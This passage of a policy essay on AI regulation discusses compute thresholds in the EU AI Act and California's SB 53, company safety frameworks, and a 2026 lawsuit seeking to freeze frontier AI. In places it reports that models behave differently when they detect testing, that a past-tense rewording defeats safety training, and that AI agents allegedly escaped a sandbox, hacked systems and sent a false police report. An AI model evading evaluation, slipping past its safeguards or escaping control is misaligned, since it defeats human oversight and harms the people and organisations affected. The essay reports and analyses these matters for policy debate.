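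Europe's experience gives the restrainers some support. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the European Union's AI Act overregulates and places excessive demands on the systems it classes as high-risk. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments presented as a simplification. Raposo thinks the changes were mostly cosmetic and mainly bought time. Collingridge's warning about entrenchment therefore applies to laws as well as machines, since a government can find a rule hard to undo even when it admits that the rule is a burden.

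Waiting to restrict AI works best when harms are small at first, easy to trace and possible to repair, because a government can then watch what happens and respond. It works less well for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, because nobody can recall them afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes a market failure that waiting will not fix. Much of the harm from AI falls on people who are not the developer's customers, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose business to a less cautious rival.

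LeCun thinks the debate on existential risk should wait until there is a design that rivals a cat. This is a weaker form of restraint, because a system that breaks into hospital computers is dangerous even if it learns badly.

### The case for dealing with present harms first

A third group thinks both sides are discussing the wrong thing. An earlier open letter, published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose paper introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots", replied that the letter drew attention to imaginary risks and away from real ones. The real risks they listed were the exploitation of workers, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their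 training data and take responsibility for what their systems do.

The formula shows why this position is worth considering. If a rule prevents 30% of a certain harm of 50 units, it is justified at a cost of up to 15 units. That limit is two and a half times the one for the speculative harm of 1,000 units at a probability of 0.02. Rules against known harms are also easier to design and test, because investigators can study actual victims.

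Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of human-level AI distracts people from immediate harms, in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Participants who read about existential risks became more worried about them, but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern throughout. The experiments measured public opinion, and legislators' time and research budgets may be easier to divert. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The second left them out to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, although it notes that a United Nations panel deals with the broader risks. Some measures, such as disclosure and incident reporting, help with both immediate harms and risks from more advanced systems, so the choice between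 the two is often less stark than people claim.

### What existing thresholds depend on

Several rules already apply only to the most powerful AI systems, so not knowing how humans learn has not prevented this kind of regulation. The table lists the main thresholds.

| Rule | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP of training computation | The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
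| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations in training, including later fine-tuning | The developer must publish safety information and report critical incidents; the largest firms have further duties |
| AI companies' own frameworks | Specified dangerous capabilities | The company adds safeguards or holds back the model |

The EU can classify a model as posing "systemic risk" without anyone having to show that it learns as people do. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, a model qualifies if technical tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, and regulators presume that it does once training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer can contest this presumption with evidence about what the model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains.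 The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's guide to the Act.

The European Commission says the figure is meant to capture the most advanced models, and that training a model of this size costs tens of millions of euros. Grok 4 used about 50 times as much computation. The Digital Omnibus left the figure unchanged, but the Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes it as under review. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million.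 By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model solely by the computation used to train it and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The law does not forbid anyone to train a model, whatever its size. From 2027, a state department must review the definitions every year and recommend changes.

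Both laws rely on the observation that AI models trained with more computation by present methods tend to be more capable. Better methods weaken this relationship. If training efficiency triples every year, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today will need only about 10^24 in two years, and a new model with the same abilities will fall below the European threshold.

A discovery about human learning could have the same effect. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in 31 years, which is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. If engineers found out how to learn as efficiently as a brain, they might build a very capable model that falls below both thresholds. European regulators could still act on the model's capabilities, but California's definition doesn't provide that option. Regulators can apply the thresholds without a theory of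 human learning, but they may have to replace them if someone develops a good one.

Companies' frameworks are more direct because they name the dangerous abilities. Twelve companies published or updated such documents in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Many contain "if-then commitments", under which a company adopts particular safeguards if a model reaches a particular capability. For example, one threshold for AI research in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework is a model that helps each of the company's researchers as much as a highly capable mid-career engineer would. In the terms used here, this is a human-level threshold. It compares the model with people only in performance, so it doesn't depend on how the model learns.

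Some of these thresholds apply even when a developer doesn't know whether a model is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protection against misuse for weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need it, though it had not established that it was. Anthropic didn't know how much the model would help an attacker, but could investigate this with tests. However, these commitments remain largely voluntary, and there is no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model.

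### Two kinds of ignorance

For safety, not knowing how AI models work matters more than not knowing how people learn. Suppose neuroscientists completed a theory of human learning. A regulator assessing a new language model would still not know whether it would help a novice make a weapon, or whether it would follow its instructions in an untested situation. With a full explanation of the model, the regulator could answer much of this without knowing how a child learns to talk.

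Ignorance of how AI systems work, then, matters more for their safety than ignorance of how humans learn. A model's knowledge is spread across billions or trillions of weights, so researchers often cannot trace why an input led to an output. They also cannot give numerical safety assurances like those engineers give for a bridge or an aircraft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one study in which developers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as before on standard tests. In other research, rewording a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get past a model's safety training.

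Even this ignorance does not justify restriction on its own, because good tests can replace understanding. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without fully knowing how it steadies mood, because trials showed what it does and at what dose it becomes poisonous. But AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and sometimes behave differently, which a drug cannot do. That makes tests of AI less reliable than drug trials, and it is a stronger reason for caution than the lack of an explanation.

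Knowing how humans learn matters for rules about how people use AI. Early evidence suggests that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking, and children's first experiences with them may shape the skills and habits they develop. A school deciding whether to let ten-year-olds write essays with a chatbot would benefit greatly from knowing how ten-year-olds learn to write. But AI's effect on human learning is a separate question from whether AI can match it.

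### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups asked the San Francisco Superior Court to halt the development of more advanced AI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies of violating California's ban on unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

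The plaintiffs allege that in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents escaped from a supposedly protected environment at OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. They say other agents gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI will go "really, really badly" at about 25%. Anthropic also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.

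From there the plaintiffs argue that the companies cannot protect the public, especially because their systems are "black boxes that Defendants do not fully understand". This argument rests on ignorance of how AI works and also cites reports of actual failures. It does not mention ignorance of how humans learn, and it would be just as strong if neuroscientists solved that problem. Part of the argument also does not depend on human-level AI, since a judge who thought AGI impossible could still be troubled by the reported failures.

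The plaintiffs seek a remedy much broader than the incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint calls it unlawful to develop AGI or superintelligence or to let AI systems improve themselves. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to bar AI systems from autonomously carrying out or directing research into such systems. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, quotes their complaint that no other industry may treat its own unsafe products "as inevitable". As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled on the allegations.

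Whatever the court decides about the law, judging a freeze as a policy requires the same quantities as judging any other rule. The incidents are good evidence that developers sometimes lose track of their systems, but the harm so far falls well short of extinction. Amodei's 25% is an informed opinion about a much larger harm, and nobody can check it against past cases. How much harm a freeze would prevent depends on whether developers outside the lawsuit, including those in China, carried on. A freeze would also give up the benefits of every system the companies did not build. A narrower order, such as requiring outside testing before AI agents get internet access, would address the incidents more directly and give up fewer benefits, but it would do less about the larger danger the plaintiffs fear.

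Some of the defendants also say they want to go more slowly. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, with outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). Companies need the waiver because coordinating exposes them to lawsuits. AI users in Florida and California have since sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that the companies illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. A government that wants a slower pace may therefore have to write a rule that allows it, even if every leading company is willing.
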